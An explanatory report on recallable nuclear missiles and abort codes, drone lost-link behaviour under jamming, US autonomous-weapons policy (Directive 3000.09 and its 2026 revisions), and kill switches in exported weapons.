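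How long an abort order has to get through depends on the phase of flight. Allen and Levin give these figures for a missile from the continental United States to Russia:

| Phase | Approximate length | Available radio links | What an abort could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost, while the engines burn | 5 minutes | Ground, sea and satellite | Destroy or redirect the missile |
| Coasting above the atmosphere | 20 to 25 minutes | Ground and satellite | Disarm the warhead |
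| Re-entry and descent | 1 minute | None at first, then probably only satellite for the last few seconds | Disarm the warhead |

The boost phase offers the most ways to reach the missile but little time to discover a mistake. A 1975 RAND report, quoted by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude "about seven minutes" after a president's decision to launch. A president who wanted to stop the missiles during boost would therefore have to reverse that decision almost at once.

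Coasting provides most of the useful time. A missile launched from a submarine takes only about half as long to reach Russia. If its boost and re-entry took as long as in the table, it would coast for roughly nine minutes, which is too short for Frankel's ten-minute broadcast. Halving the broadcast to five minutes would double the power to about 24 watts, which is easy to supply, but would leave commanders only about four minutes of coasting to decide. Submarine missiles also carry about four warheads each, by Allen and Levin's count, and each warhead would need its own receiver after separation.

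During re-entry, the heated air around the warhead becomes plasma, an electrically charged gas that blocks radio waves. The plasma clears a few seconds before detonation. Allen and Levin point out that GPS satellites send data at 50 bits a second, which they consider more than enough for an abort. That rate is enough during the coasting phase. In the last few seconds, a 32-bit code would take 0.64 seconds and might get through, but a 512-bit digital signature would take more than ten seconds. A designer who wanted to use those last seconds would need a shorter code or a faster link.

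Their figure for signal strength seems to contain a misprint. The article gives "about 100 decibels per milliwatt", which must mean 100 decibels below a milliwatt, or a tenth of a trillionth of a watt. That signal is about 1,500 times stronger than the one in Frankel's estimate, and so harder to jam. To send it, Frankel's satellite would need about 18 kilowatts instead of 12 watts. Satellites in lower orbits or with narrower beams would need much less, and Allen and Levin mention antennas that focus the signal.

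Setting the keys just before launch would protect them from earlier theft and make old recordings useless. But the people who can send an abort need a copy of each key, and they would have to receive it in the same few minutes. A rogue crew could load a key that nobody else had. A submarine would have to transmit its keys, which might reveal its position, or choose them from a list that headquarters already held. Designers could block launch until headquarters confirmed the key, but then an enemy who cut communications could prevent retaliation. Frankel's missiles send each new code to the control centre in peacetime. This gives spies more time to steal the codes, but headquarters would already have them if there were an unauthorised launch.

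A missile that never transmits cannot confirm that it has received an abort order. Headquarters could repeat the order, but would have to learn from radar or satellites whether it had worked. These could detect that the missile had blown up, but not that its warhead had been disarmed. Allen and Levin do not explain how the target country would know that a disarmed warhead was harmless. That problem led Frankel to consider a nuclear explosion as proof.

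They also suggest redirecting the missile into outer space. An intercontinental missile reaches about seven kilometres a second, well short of the 11 it would need to escape the Earth, so it would still fall back. Redirecting it could change where it landed, perhaps to an ocean.

The proposal assumes that nobody has tampered with the missile's electronics. Allen and Levin cite the secure chip plant at Sandia and recent advances in chip security. But an abort system would also depend on equipment outside the missile. Borja describes a 2018 inspector general's report which found that three Air Force programmes had not followed some procedures for guarding against sabotage by suppliers. One was the network of early-warning satellites, and another a set of terminals for sending nuclear orders by satellite. In tests of those terminals in 2015, some emergency messages arrived corrupted and others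 did not arrive at all. Faults in the satellites might interfere with detecting a launch, and faults in the terminals with sending the abort, even if the missile's receiver were secure.

### Official reviews

Frankel had found no official study of abort systems, but the US government began one at about the time his article appeared. From 1990 to 1992 an independent commission reviewed the safeguards on US nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, reports in its *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) that the commission's tasks included assessing whether destruct devices on all of the weapons were desirable and feasible. The summary's Korean edition lists remote destruction as the subject of one of five study groups.

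The government has released the commission's report only in redacted form, and large parts of the review are still secret. Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, identifies one concrete result. In the late 1990s the Navy added coded control devices to its Trident submarine missiles, but these devices act only before launch.

During the Biden administration, NTI's co-chairs, former energy secretary Ernest Moniz and former senator Sam Nunn, called in *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* for a new review of nuclear safeguards that would re-examine destruct devices. In its defence legislation for 2022, Congress ordered a review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons. NTI reports that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing, although Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that this had not yet happened. By then the Trump administration had said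 nothing publicly about the review, so it is unclear whether the reviewers considered destruct devices.

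## Would recallable nuclear missiles make war less likely?

If engineers solved the problems of the abort code, so that a president could destroy a nuclear missile in flight and no enemy could, a stray missile would be much less likely to start a war. The effect on deliberate launches is harder to judge. Leaders who knew they could recall missiles might launch them on weaker evidence, and the country in the missiles' path might retaliate before the leaders changed their minds.

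The main argument for recall is that it would give a president more time to find a mistake. A missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, quote an estimate that a president would have at most twelve of those minutes to choose a response, because warning crews must first identify the attack and commanders must explain the options. Frankel's 20 extra minutes, while the president's own missiles are in the air, would more than double the time for finding a mistake.

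### Which launches could an abort undo?

Mosher (2004), in *Choices For U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, a briefing from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, divides wrongful launches into three types:

| Type of launch | Examples | What an abort would need |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | A rogue commander or a terrorist fires a missile | Somebody else detects the launch and has a code that still works |
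| By mistake | A training accident or a malfunction | The owner detects the launch and acts during the flight |
| Deliberate, on false information | A faulty warning system, a harmless event or a simulated attack convinces leaders that they are under attack | Leaders discover their own error during the flight |

An accidental launch is the easiest to undo, because nobody wanted it and nobody has to admit to a bad decision. It is also the type of launch that the United States now least needs the ability to abort. Brown and Lewis report that American missiles are normally aimed at the open ocean, so one that launched itself would probably fall into the sea. That practice dates from the 1990s, and the Minuteman that seemed about to launch itself in 1984 was aimed at Russia.

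Aiming missiles at the ocean offers less protection against an unauthorised launch, because a rogue crew might pick a real target. An abort suits this case well because few missiles would be in the air, communications would probably be working, and the president would have no doubt that the launch was wrong.

Launches on false information are the most dangerous, since a president might fire hundreds of missiles at once. An abort would help only if leaders found their error in time, but they would often get strong evidence of it. Suppose that sensors report missiles due to land in 30 minutes, and the president launches at minute 20. Warheads from a real attack would start exploding at minute 30, so if nothing has exploded by minute 35, the warning was almost certainly false. The president's missiles would still have about 15 minutes to fly, but they could be stopped only with an abort system.

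Other errors would last longer. Mosher's list includes leaders mistaking an accidental nuclear explosion on their own territory for an attack, or blaming the wrong country for a terrorist attack. In those cases a bomb has gone off, and working out whose it was could take far more than 20 minutes. Correcting a known error can also be slow, as it was with the false emergency alert of 1971.

### Launch on warning

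Launches on false information are a serious risk largely because of a policy called launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the first warhead lands. American officials also call it launch under attack, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically during the Cold War (National Security Archive, 2019). The policy exists because silos can't move. An enemy who knows where they are can try to destroy the missiles inside, but will fail if the missiles have already been launched.

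An early objection to launching missiles on warning of an attack was that they could not be recalled. In a study from around 1960, the planning board of the National Security Council noted that bombers could be called back after a false warning. It doubted that US policy would allow the launch of "irrecallable" missiles solely on information from a warning system. According to a witness, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he and President Kennedy were in office, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure enough survived an attack.

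Warning satellites came into service in the early 1970s. Blair recalled practising launch on warning a hundred times as a Minuteman officer in those years. By 1979 the US war plan included the option. William Odom, an officer on the White House national security staff, urged the Carter administration to cancel it. He thought the warning systems were not good enough and the missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. The administration kept the option. President Reagan later directed that the United States should not rely on launch on warning irrevocably, but should leave Soviet planners unsure whether it would do so.

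The policy still applies to American silo missiles, and its main advantage is low cost, according to the Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM ‘Window of Vulnerability’ Still Lingers*. One alternative was to shuttle 200 large MX missiles among 5,000 shelters on 8,000 miles of special road.

Frankel thought that recall would make the threat to launch on warning more believable. An enemy planning a surprise attack might expect that a president with only a few minutes to decide would hesitate until it was too late. The enemy could be less confident of this if the president could launch some of the silo missiles and then spend 20 minutes checking the warning. Supporters of launch on warning see this as a stronger deterrent, but critics see it as a danger, because the threat becomes more believable only if presidents become more likely to carry it out, including on a false alarm.

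Frankel cites the physicist Richard Garwin's 1979 article, *Launch Under Attack to Redress Minuteman Vulnerability*, for its discussion of destruct systems and launch on warning together. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin, 1987* (1987), Garwin said that nobody should plan to rely on launching under attack, but that it was valuable as a last resort if a country's other forces unexpectedly became vulnerable. He hoped the Soviet Union could do it too, because a government that couldn't might feel it had to strike first. Recall would fit this position well, since it would make the last resort less dangerous without removing it.

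This gain in deterrence is worth something only if the silo missiles need to launch early. Critics writing in War on the Rocks use published data on missile accuracy and silo hardness to argue that enough missiles would survive an attack that launching early adds no deterrence. If they are right, a president could wait to see whether the reported warheads arrived. Brown and Lewis recommend plans that would let a president hold the missiles back for days. Such plans would give the president much more than 20 extra minutes, without an abort code that a spy could steal.

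Recall is most useful to a country that plans to launch its missiles on warning of an attack and refuses to change that policy. A country that did change it would need recall mainly for accidents and rogue crews. But political criticism of such policies doesn't always change them. George W. Bush and Barack Obama both criticised the high alert of American missiles as candidates, then kept it as president.

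### Would leaders launch sooner?

A president who can recall missiles has less to fear from launching them by mistake. Suppose a president thinks a mistaken attack would be 99 times as bad as losing the silo missiles by waiting. Without recall, the president should launch only when at least 99 per cent sure that the enemy is attacking. If recall would undo nine in ten mistaken launches, that threshold would fall to 91 per cent.

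This isn't foolish in itself, because recall would have made mistakes less costly. The trouble starts if the president overrates the abort system or forgets that the other side can react. Let *r* be the chance that leaders discover a false alarm and abort the missiles in time, and *q* the chance that the target country retaliates even so. Without recall, assume that every launch on a false alarm ends in nuclear war. With it, the chance falls to

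(1 − *r*) + *rq*.

The number of wars would therefore rise only if leaders launched on false alarms more often by a factor greater than one divided by this figure:

| | Target never retaliates after an abort | Target retaliates one time in five | Target retaliates half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders abort nine false launches in ten | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Leaders abort half of false launches | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

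If aborts usually worked and the target waited, recall would do more harm than good only if it made leaders ten times as willing to launch on false alarms, and such a large increase is hard to believe. In the worst case in the table, an increase of a third would be enough. Nobody can measure how much more willing leaders would become, because no country has ever launched nuclear missiles on a false alarm. The effect would probably be largest in a crisis, when, according to a later RAND paper, leaders may already be psychologically or strategically predisposed to launch.

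A recalled bomber can land and refuel, but an aborted missile is lost, which may also discourage a president from launching casually. A president who fired every silo missile on a false warning and then destroyed them in flight would have none left, and an enemy might fake an attack to provoke this. Garwin saw a similar weakness in a plan to move MX missiles to new shelters on warning. The Soviets could feint to bring the missiles into the open and then hit them with missiles from submarines. The risk of such tricks is a good reason to launch only a fraction of the force, as Frankel suggested.

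### Bluffing with missiles in flight

A president might also launch missiles as a threat, intending to destroy them if the other side gave way. Frankel calls this playing "chicken" with nuclear weapons and says that 40 years of nuclear history hardly suggest it is realistic.

That history is weak evidence that leaders wouldn't launch a recallable missile as a bluff, because no leader in those years had one. They had recallable bombers, but those could circle as a signal until their fuel ran low. A missile can't wait in flight, and on radar a bluff looks the same as an attack. An opponent who launches on warning might fire before the bluffing president had heard an answer. The risk of being destroyed is a better reason to expect leaders not to try it.

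### Would the target country wait?

Even a mistaken launch that was promptly aborted could start a war if the target country retaliated before it saw the missiles destroyed. Frankel proposed building something like the Washington–Moscow hotline into every abort centre, so that the target would know at once where to look.

The target's leaders would also be short of time. In the earlier example, American leaders realised 15 minutes after launching that the warning was false. If Russian leaders work to deadlines like the American ones, many of them would have decided by then or be about to. Recalling the missiles at any point in the 20 minutes could therefore save the target, but only an early recall could prevent its retaliation.

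Poor warning equipment makes this worse in some ways and better in others. The Carnegie Endowment's *Beyond the Nuclear Shadow* (2003) summarises a seminar at which Mosher and his colleague Lowell Schwartz said that the one Russian satellite assigned to North America could see the US missile fields only a quarter of the time, and that as few as 20 Russian warheads might have survived an American attack. Leaders in that position have little time to check a warning and a strong reason to launch at once. But they might never notice a missile that its owner destroyed early. Frankel pointed out that a missile blown up while its engines were burning would not yet have appeared on the target's radar.

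Whether recall prevents war also depends on how many missiles were launched. One missile cannot disarm a large nuclear power, so its leaders lose little by waiting to see whether the owner destroys the missile. Hundreds of missiles might disarm it, and a call from Washington promising to destroy them could be a trick to delay retaliation. Recall is therefore most likely to keep the peace after a small accidental launch and least likely to do so after a mass launch based on false information.

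More countries may soon be unwilling to wait for an attack to land before launching their own missiles. *Lt Gen Gebara Written Posture Statement*, US Air Force testimony to Congress, reports that China is moving to launch on warning. The National Security Archive reads Vladimir Putin's remarks in October 2018 as a strong sign that Russia already has such a posture.

### Reliability and resolve

The remaining objections are that the ability to recall missiles would make them less reliable, and that it would make an enemy doubt that a president would go through with retaliation.

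The retired submarine commanders whom Frankel consulted worried mainly about reliability, but a small, independent failure rate in the receivers would make little difference to an enemy's plans. The commanders disliked PALs even more, so Frankel thought a destruct system might do the same job with less resistance. He also hoped publicly studying the idea might revive interest in PALs for naval weapons, which he admitted would be much cheaper. Submarine missiles now have coded locks, so a destruct system would be an extra safeguard rather than a substitute.

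The effect of recall on resolve is harder to judge. An enemy might attack, wait for the retaliation to launch, and then use the 20 minutes to offer a ceasefire or threaten more cities. According to Ellsberg, Air Force officers did not want a recall code for bombers partly because a president might give in to such pressure. Allen and Levin see the same possibility as a benefit, because they want the president to be able to abort an attack in case of "accident or reconciliation".

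An attacker would be taking an enormous risk by betting that a president would back down, and stopping the silo missiles alone would not prevent retaliation. Allen and Levin estimate that about half of the active American arsenal is on submarines. If only the silo missiles carried receivers, the submarines could still retaliate with weapons that nobody could recall. Garwin similarly thought no Soviet leader would attack the silos while submarines and bombers could strike back. A government could remove any remaining doubt about whether it would retaliate by making retaliation automatic, but it would then lose the chance to correct a mistake.

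### RAND's ten options

In 2001 Sam Nunn, who had recently co-founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), proposed that the United States, Russia and other countries put self-destruct devices on their nuclear missiles. According to Cole (2001) in *Strategic Weapons*, he argued that the devices would protect against accidental and unauthorised launches more cheaply and effectively than missile defence.

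Unlike a missile defence, which protects the country that buys it from other countries' accidents, a destruct system protects other countries from its owner's accidents. The owner gains mainly by avoiding retaliation. As Frankel observed, each side benefits if the other installs one. Each government would therefore prefer the other to go first, since the owner pays for the system and risks a spy stealing the codes. A joint programme would ease this problem. Frankel suggested that the two countries share the relay satellites and their launch costs, with each country's secret circuits in a separate package on board.

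NTI then paid for a study of the wider problem. According to NTI's *Nunn Urges Presidents Bush and Putin to Address Nuclear Dangers*, it commissioned *Beyond the Nuclear Shadow* from Mosher and three colleagues at RAND, who published it in 2003. They examined ten ways to reduce the risk of accidental or unauthorised use, including destruct-after-launch systems. Mosher's briefing arranges the options roughly as follows:

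| Timing | Options |
|---|---|
| Within a year | Stand down weapons due for elimination under the 2002 Moscow Treaty; move missile submarines away from Russia; move attack submarines away too; lower the readiness of 150 silo missiles; commit money to Russia's early-warning system |
| 2 to 3 years | Put warning sensors outside American and Russian silos; remove the highly accurate W-88 warheads from Trident missiles |
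| 5 to 7 years | Install a midcourse destruct system; deploy limited missile defences |
| Later | Lower the readiness of all nuclear forces |

The team applied the same criteria to every option and compared versions with and without verification. Mosher's briefing does not list the criteria or give a separate conclusion about destruct systems, but it emphasises that safety and US–Russian relations affect each other, so each option had to be judged on both.

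At the Carnegie seminar, Mosher said the overall timetable was slow because new systems take time to develop and test, both sides must be confident that the systems will not produce false alarms, and trust may take many years to build. These reasons all apply to a destruct system. RAND probably chose a midcourse system, although it is harder to engineer, because one that worked only during boost would leave leaders almost no time to discover a mistake. The plan called for consultations on destruct systems before the medium-term stage, which makes sense if neither government wants to go first.

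Mosher praised the silo sensors most, even though Nunn had sponsored the study and had a proposal of his own. Heat, noise, motion and video detectors would report to a monitoring centre in the other country, so if a radar showed an attack, officers there could check whether any missiles had left their silos. The sensors could prevent a launch based on false information, whereas a destruct system could only try to stop the missiles after launch. The sensors would also be cheap, and nobody could use them to stop a missile. But they would not cover submarines, and Mosher stressed that no single step would remove the danger.

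RAND's medium-term stage was supposed to end in 2010. The United States did build limited missile defences, but the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) reported that missiles still could not be recalled or retargeted after launch and had no self-destruct mechanism.

The official "failsafe" review of nuclear safeguards, which ended in 2024, gave the government another chance to consider the idea. Its aim, according to NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*, was to find ways to prevent unauthorised, inadvertent or mistaken use, including use after a false warning. *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024), by a former National Security Council official, lists destroying missiles launched by mistake as a possible failsafe measure. NTI's public account of the finished review gives no findings on destruct systems or any other subject.

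## What do drones and autonomous weapons do when the control link is jammed?

Most military drones carry a radio receiver, so their operators can stop them in flight, which nobody can do with an armed nuclear missile. But an enemy can jam the link that carries the stop order, and hills, software faults and broken antennas can also interrupt it. Designers therefore choose in advance what an uncrewed vehicle will do when it loses contact with its operator, which is called its lost-link behaviour. A drone can either carry on without contact or halt when its permission lapses, and there are several ways to do each.

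### Six responses to a lost link

| Lost-link behaviour | Who gains from jamming an intended attack | Can a late stop order still arrive? |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The defender saves the target, but the attacker keeps the drone | It is needed only if the return goes wrong |
| Loiter | The defender gains time until the link recovers | Yes, while the fuel lasts |
| Land | The defender saves the target and may capture the drone | It is no longer needed |
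| Self-destruct | The defender saves the target and the attacker loses the drone | It is no longer needed |
| Continue to a chosen target | The defender gains nothing, and only blocks a recall | Only if the drone leaves the jammed area before impact |
| Go on selecting targets | The defender gains nothing, and may face more attacks | Perhaps between attacks, if the link recovers |

PX4, the open-source autopilot, lets users choose among several of these, including holding position, returning, landing and shutting off the motors. Returning suits an expensive, reusable drone, but the return can fail. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight from Maryland. A software fault kept it from following its return procedure, and it entered restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control.

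In September 2009, operators lost control of a US Air Force MQ-9 Reaper over Afghanistan, and it headed for the border with Tajikistan. An F-15E fighter hit its engine with a missile to stop it. The operators then regained contact and steered the damaged drone into a mountain. A fighter can stop a drone that has lost its control link, but it has to be close enough, and most weapons fly too fast for this to work.

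An enemy can also exploit a drone's predictable return. Iran captured an American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone nearly intact in December 2011. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that his colleagues had jammed its control link and then spoofed its satellite navigation, so that it landed in Iran instead of at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction, and neither account has been publicly proven. If the engineer was right, authenticating commands would not have saved the drone, because the Iranians spoofed its navigation signals without sending it any commands.

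Loitering gives commanders the most time to decide. The Block IV version of the US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile, in service since 2004, can circle over an area while commanders send it a new target by satellite or direct it away from its original one. However, circling uses fuel and gives air defences more time to shoot the weapon down.

Landing and self-destruction both end the attack, so they differ mainly in what they leave behind. If a drone lands in enemy territory, the enemy may capture its cryptographic keys along with its electronics. Self-destruction protects these secrets better, but it destroys the drone even when the jamming is brief, and it drops debris on anyone below.

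Some weapons have an abort function that works until shortly before impact. The Switchblade 300, made by the American company AeroVironment, is a small loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that waits over an area and then dives onto a target. Its operator can call off the attack seconds before impact. The operator of Israel's larger Harop can also abort a dive and send the drone back to circling. Both functions need a working control link when the weapon is closest to the target and to any jammer beside it.

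The British and French cruise missile Storm Shadow can abort an attack without a radio message. Near the end of its flight, it compares the view from an infrared camera with a stored picture of the target. If they do not match, and the planners judged that a miss would endanger too many people, the missile can fly to a crash point they chose beforehand. An enemy cannot block this abort by jamming or trigger it with a forged order, because it does not depend on a radio order. But the check only tests whether the missile has found the planned target, so a commander who learns that the attack was a mistake cannot use it to stop the missile.

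On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, used remotely piloted drones to attack bombers at several Russian air bases. According to the SBU, some drones lost their signal and used onboard artificial intelligence to complete the mission along a planned route. Jamming those drones would not have saved the bombers, but it would have prevented operators from calling off the attack.

A weapon that selects its own targets may not need a control link at all. Israel's Harpy, an older relative of the Harop, searches an area for enemy radars and dives on one it detects. Ukraine's military intelligence reported in June 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U also searches for and selects targets by itself, using a small commercial AI computer. The Harpy reacts to a particular kind of radio signal, so it has far fewer ways to pick the wrong target than software that interprets camera images.

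### How jamming changed drones in Ukraine

Much of the front in Ukraine is within range of a jammer. Ukraine's first-person-view drones are small and cheap, and an operator steers them by watching video from an onboard camera. In February 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of these drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming was one of several causes, and the failure rate varied with the pilot's skill and the part of the front.

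The control link is weakest near the target, because radio signals fade with the square of the distance. Suppose the operator is 10 kilometres from the target, and a jammer of equal power stands beside it. Frequency hopping lets the drone receive commands even when the jamming is up to 100 times stronger than the operator's signal. The link then fails when the jammer is ten times closer to the drone than the operator is, which happens about 900 metres from the target. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone covers that distance in 33 seconds. A jammer with 100 times the power would break the link halfway to the target.

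Designers have responded to jamming in two main ways, with nearly opposite effects on recall. The first is to replace the radio with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds from a spool on the drone as it flies. Russia used fibre-optic drones in the Kursk region from 2024, and by 2025 both sides were using them in large numbers, commonly with 10 to 20 kilometres of fibre. The operator keeps a clear picture until impact, and the drone emits no radio signal for the enemy to detect.

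Fibre improves both protection and recall, because an enemy would have to reach the fibre itself to block a genuine stop order or inject a forged one. But the spool takes up weight that could go to explosives or batteries, the fibre can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range, which makes it useless for long-range missiles. The fibre also covers only the last part of the chain of command, from operator to drone. If jamming keeps headquarters from reaching the operator by radio, the operator will carry out an attack that headquarters wants to stop.

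The other response is terminal guidance. While the link still works, the operator marks a target on the video, and software on the drone follows that patch of the image and steers towards it. Kateryna Bondar of the research institute CSIS reported in March 2025 that this had raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need nearly seven drones per hit without guidance and between one and two with it. The comparison was not controlled, so operators may have used the better drones against easier targets or trained more carefully with them. Still, an improvement of that size explains the demand for guidance kits. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced that it would send Ukraine 33,000 of them under a Pentagon contract.

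Terminal guidance removes the defender's main reason for jamming, but it also lets a weapon finish its attack when a stop order cannot reach it. This risk is greater when the link is lost earlier. In the example above, a commander who discovers a mistake at a random moment of the six-minute flight has about a 9 per cent chance of doing so in the last 900 metres, when it is too late to send a stop order. With the more powerful jammer, the chance of discovering it too late is about 50 per cent. Software that can steer for longer lets operators attack through wider belts of jamming, but each extra kilometre lengthens the part of the flight in which nobody can recall the weapon.

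Some of this loss is avoidable. A drone could keep its receiver on during terminal guidance and turn away if it received a valid stop order. Steering by video needs a continuous stream of data, but a stop order can be a few dozen bits long, so a slow, heavily protected channel might still carry the order after the video had failed. Strong enough jamming could still block that channel, and adding it would raise the cost of a drone that its makers try to keep cheap.

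### What US policy requires

The main American rules on these choices are in Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the first version, its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Under both, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, so a drone that homes in on a vehicle its operator marked is semi-autonomous, even if it strikes after losing its link.

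The directive requires designs that let people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that it does not require a "human in the loop" either.

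The two versions differ in several ways that affect a weapon's behaviour under jamming:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| A weapon cannot keep within them | It ends the attack or seeks operator input | The same |
| Communications fail | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not select new targets | No specific rule |
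| Outside interference | Guard against "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" | Guard against "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system" |
| What testing must do | "Ensure" that the weapon works as intended | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those at sites or on vehicles with people present | Also weapons on a network away from the people they defend, and weapons defending uncrewed vehicles |

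Under the 2012 rule on lost communications, a weapon could not gain more freedom to choose its targets when its link failed. Dropping the rule may have changed less than it seems to, because the 2023 version exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if it has no autonomous mode. A drone that began selecting its own targets after losing its link would have such a mode, so it would normally need approval. But senior officials could approve it, and the 2023 version no longer includes a specific instruction to designers about lost communications.

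The limits on time and area still end an attack when the control link is jammed. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the Department cannot field an autonomous weapon without such limits. For example, a drone with a 30-minute limit and a speed of 150 kilometres an hour could fly no more than 75 kilometres before it had to end its attack or get new instructions. An onboard timer needs no outside signal, but an enemy might defeat a geographic limit by spoofing the drone's satellite navigation.

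However, a lost link does not by itself trigger this rule. A jammed weapon may continue its attack if it can still finish within its limits. For example, a weapon with a 30-minute limit that destroys the wrong target in 20 minutes still complies with the directive.

The requirement that operators be able to deactivate a weapon is also narrow. Both versions call for "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions", but they place this among the rules for the interface between operator and machine. An off switch on a well-designed console therefore satisfies the wording whether or not its signal reaches the weapon. The 2023 version adds a broader principle that people should be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems showing "unintended behavior", but this may not cover a weapon flying as programmed towards a target chosen by mistake.

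The directive's new wording about interference covers more of the problem than loss of control to an outsider, which suggests a hijacked weapon. Interference also includes an outsider blocking the operator's commands without issuing any, or making the weapon halt. Human Rights Watch (2023), which criticised the new directive, says the directive's list of possible causes of failure, which includes degraded communications, jamming and spoofing, repeats the one from 2012.

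The 2023 text also defines minimising failures, which requires designers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. Scharre notes that this does not mean zero. The definition treats safety as a trade-off with military usefulness, which is realistic, but it doesn't give an acceptable rate. It is also unclear whether an attack counts as unintended if the weapon misses a stop order. An unintended attack is one on people or objects that commanders "did not intend to be the targets", and a commander who sends a stop order did intend the target at launch.

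Anti-tamper protection may also conflict with the requirement that engineers be able to reprogram an autonomous weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Reviewers must confirm that they can before the weapon is fielded. An enemy who gained the same access could change what the weapon does, including how it responds to a stop order. Restricting that access more tightly makes such an attack harder but could also delay an urgent correction.

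The change in the last row of the table may matter most for recall. Under the 2012 exemption for supervised defensive weapons, people were expected to be at the site or aboard the vehicle, where, as Scharre points out, they could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The 2023 version allows the weapon to be elsewhere on a network and also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The operator must still be able to end an attack before it does unacceptable damage, but that ability may now depend entirely on a link that an enemy can jam. The directive does not specify whether a supervised weapon that has lost contact with its supervisor still qualifies for the exemption.

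### The 2026 revision

In June, President Trump ordered an update to the 2023 rules in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The update was due by early September, with annual reviews to follow, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Any version issued since then may have changed the rules.

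The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as people's ability to monitor a system's operation and take corrective action. Jamming can prevent both. The memorandum doesn't explain how a weapon should remain controllable when its link is down, which would be a natural subject for the updated directive.

The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June, would require mechanisms for operators to intervene in or end an attack, and fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control when a weapon is "degraded, jammed, spoofed, or under adversarial attack". The second requirement is demanding because jamming prevents an operator from taking manual control by radio. A fibre-optic cable, a second radio channel or a person beside the weapon might meet it. Otherwise, the weapon would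 have to return or loiter until the link recovered. However, the bill applies these requirements only as far as practicable and "when appropriate given system design".

The bill's testing rules may prove more useful. Before the military could field a weapon, an independent team would have to attack its vulnerabilities under realistic jamming, spoofing and disrupted communications. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would then certify the result, but the Pentagon's budget request would have cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee put substantial parts of the bill into its draft of the annual defence law. In summer 2026 it was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the committee's text.

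Military doctrine was meanwhile moving towards relying on people less to start an attack and more to stop one. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, carrying a Bloomberg report, describes April 2026 targeting guidance that forecasts a shift from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

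If the guidance came into effect, a lost link would have different consequences. Jamming prevents new attacks when a human has to initiate each one. If software initiates the attacks and a human only monitors them, jamming stops the human from monitoring, and the attacks continue unless the designers have made them depend on renewed permission.

### Kill switches in exported weapons

A weapon's manufacturer or the government that sold it may also want to stop it. In 2014 the Islamic State captured large amounts of American equipment from the Iraqi army. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, responded in Scientific American by proposing that the United States build remote kill switches into the heavy weapons it supplies to others. Owners could already disable a stolen phone remotely, and he argued that a government should be able to do the same with a stolen tank.

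A switch that disables a tank when it receives a signal would work poorly against a captor, who has time to remove the antenna or park the tank under a metal roof. A tank that needed a fresh code every month would be harder to steal, because blocking the signal would make it stop. But an ally whose codes failed to arrive during a war would also lose the use of its tanks. In either design, anti-tamper protection would have to hold for months against mechanics with a workshop, which is harder than protecting a missile during its flight.

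One objection to Zittrain is that an enemy might find the switch and use it. A common code for a whole fleet would repeat the danger that General Power saw in destruct charges on missiles. Another objection is that the supplier might misuse the switch. Buyers would be paying for weapons that a foreign government could turn off during a dispute, and many would look for another seller. Giving each vehicle its own code would reduce the danger from an enemy but not from the supplier, which would legitimately hold all the codes.

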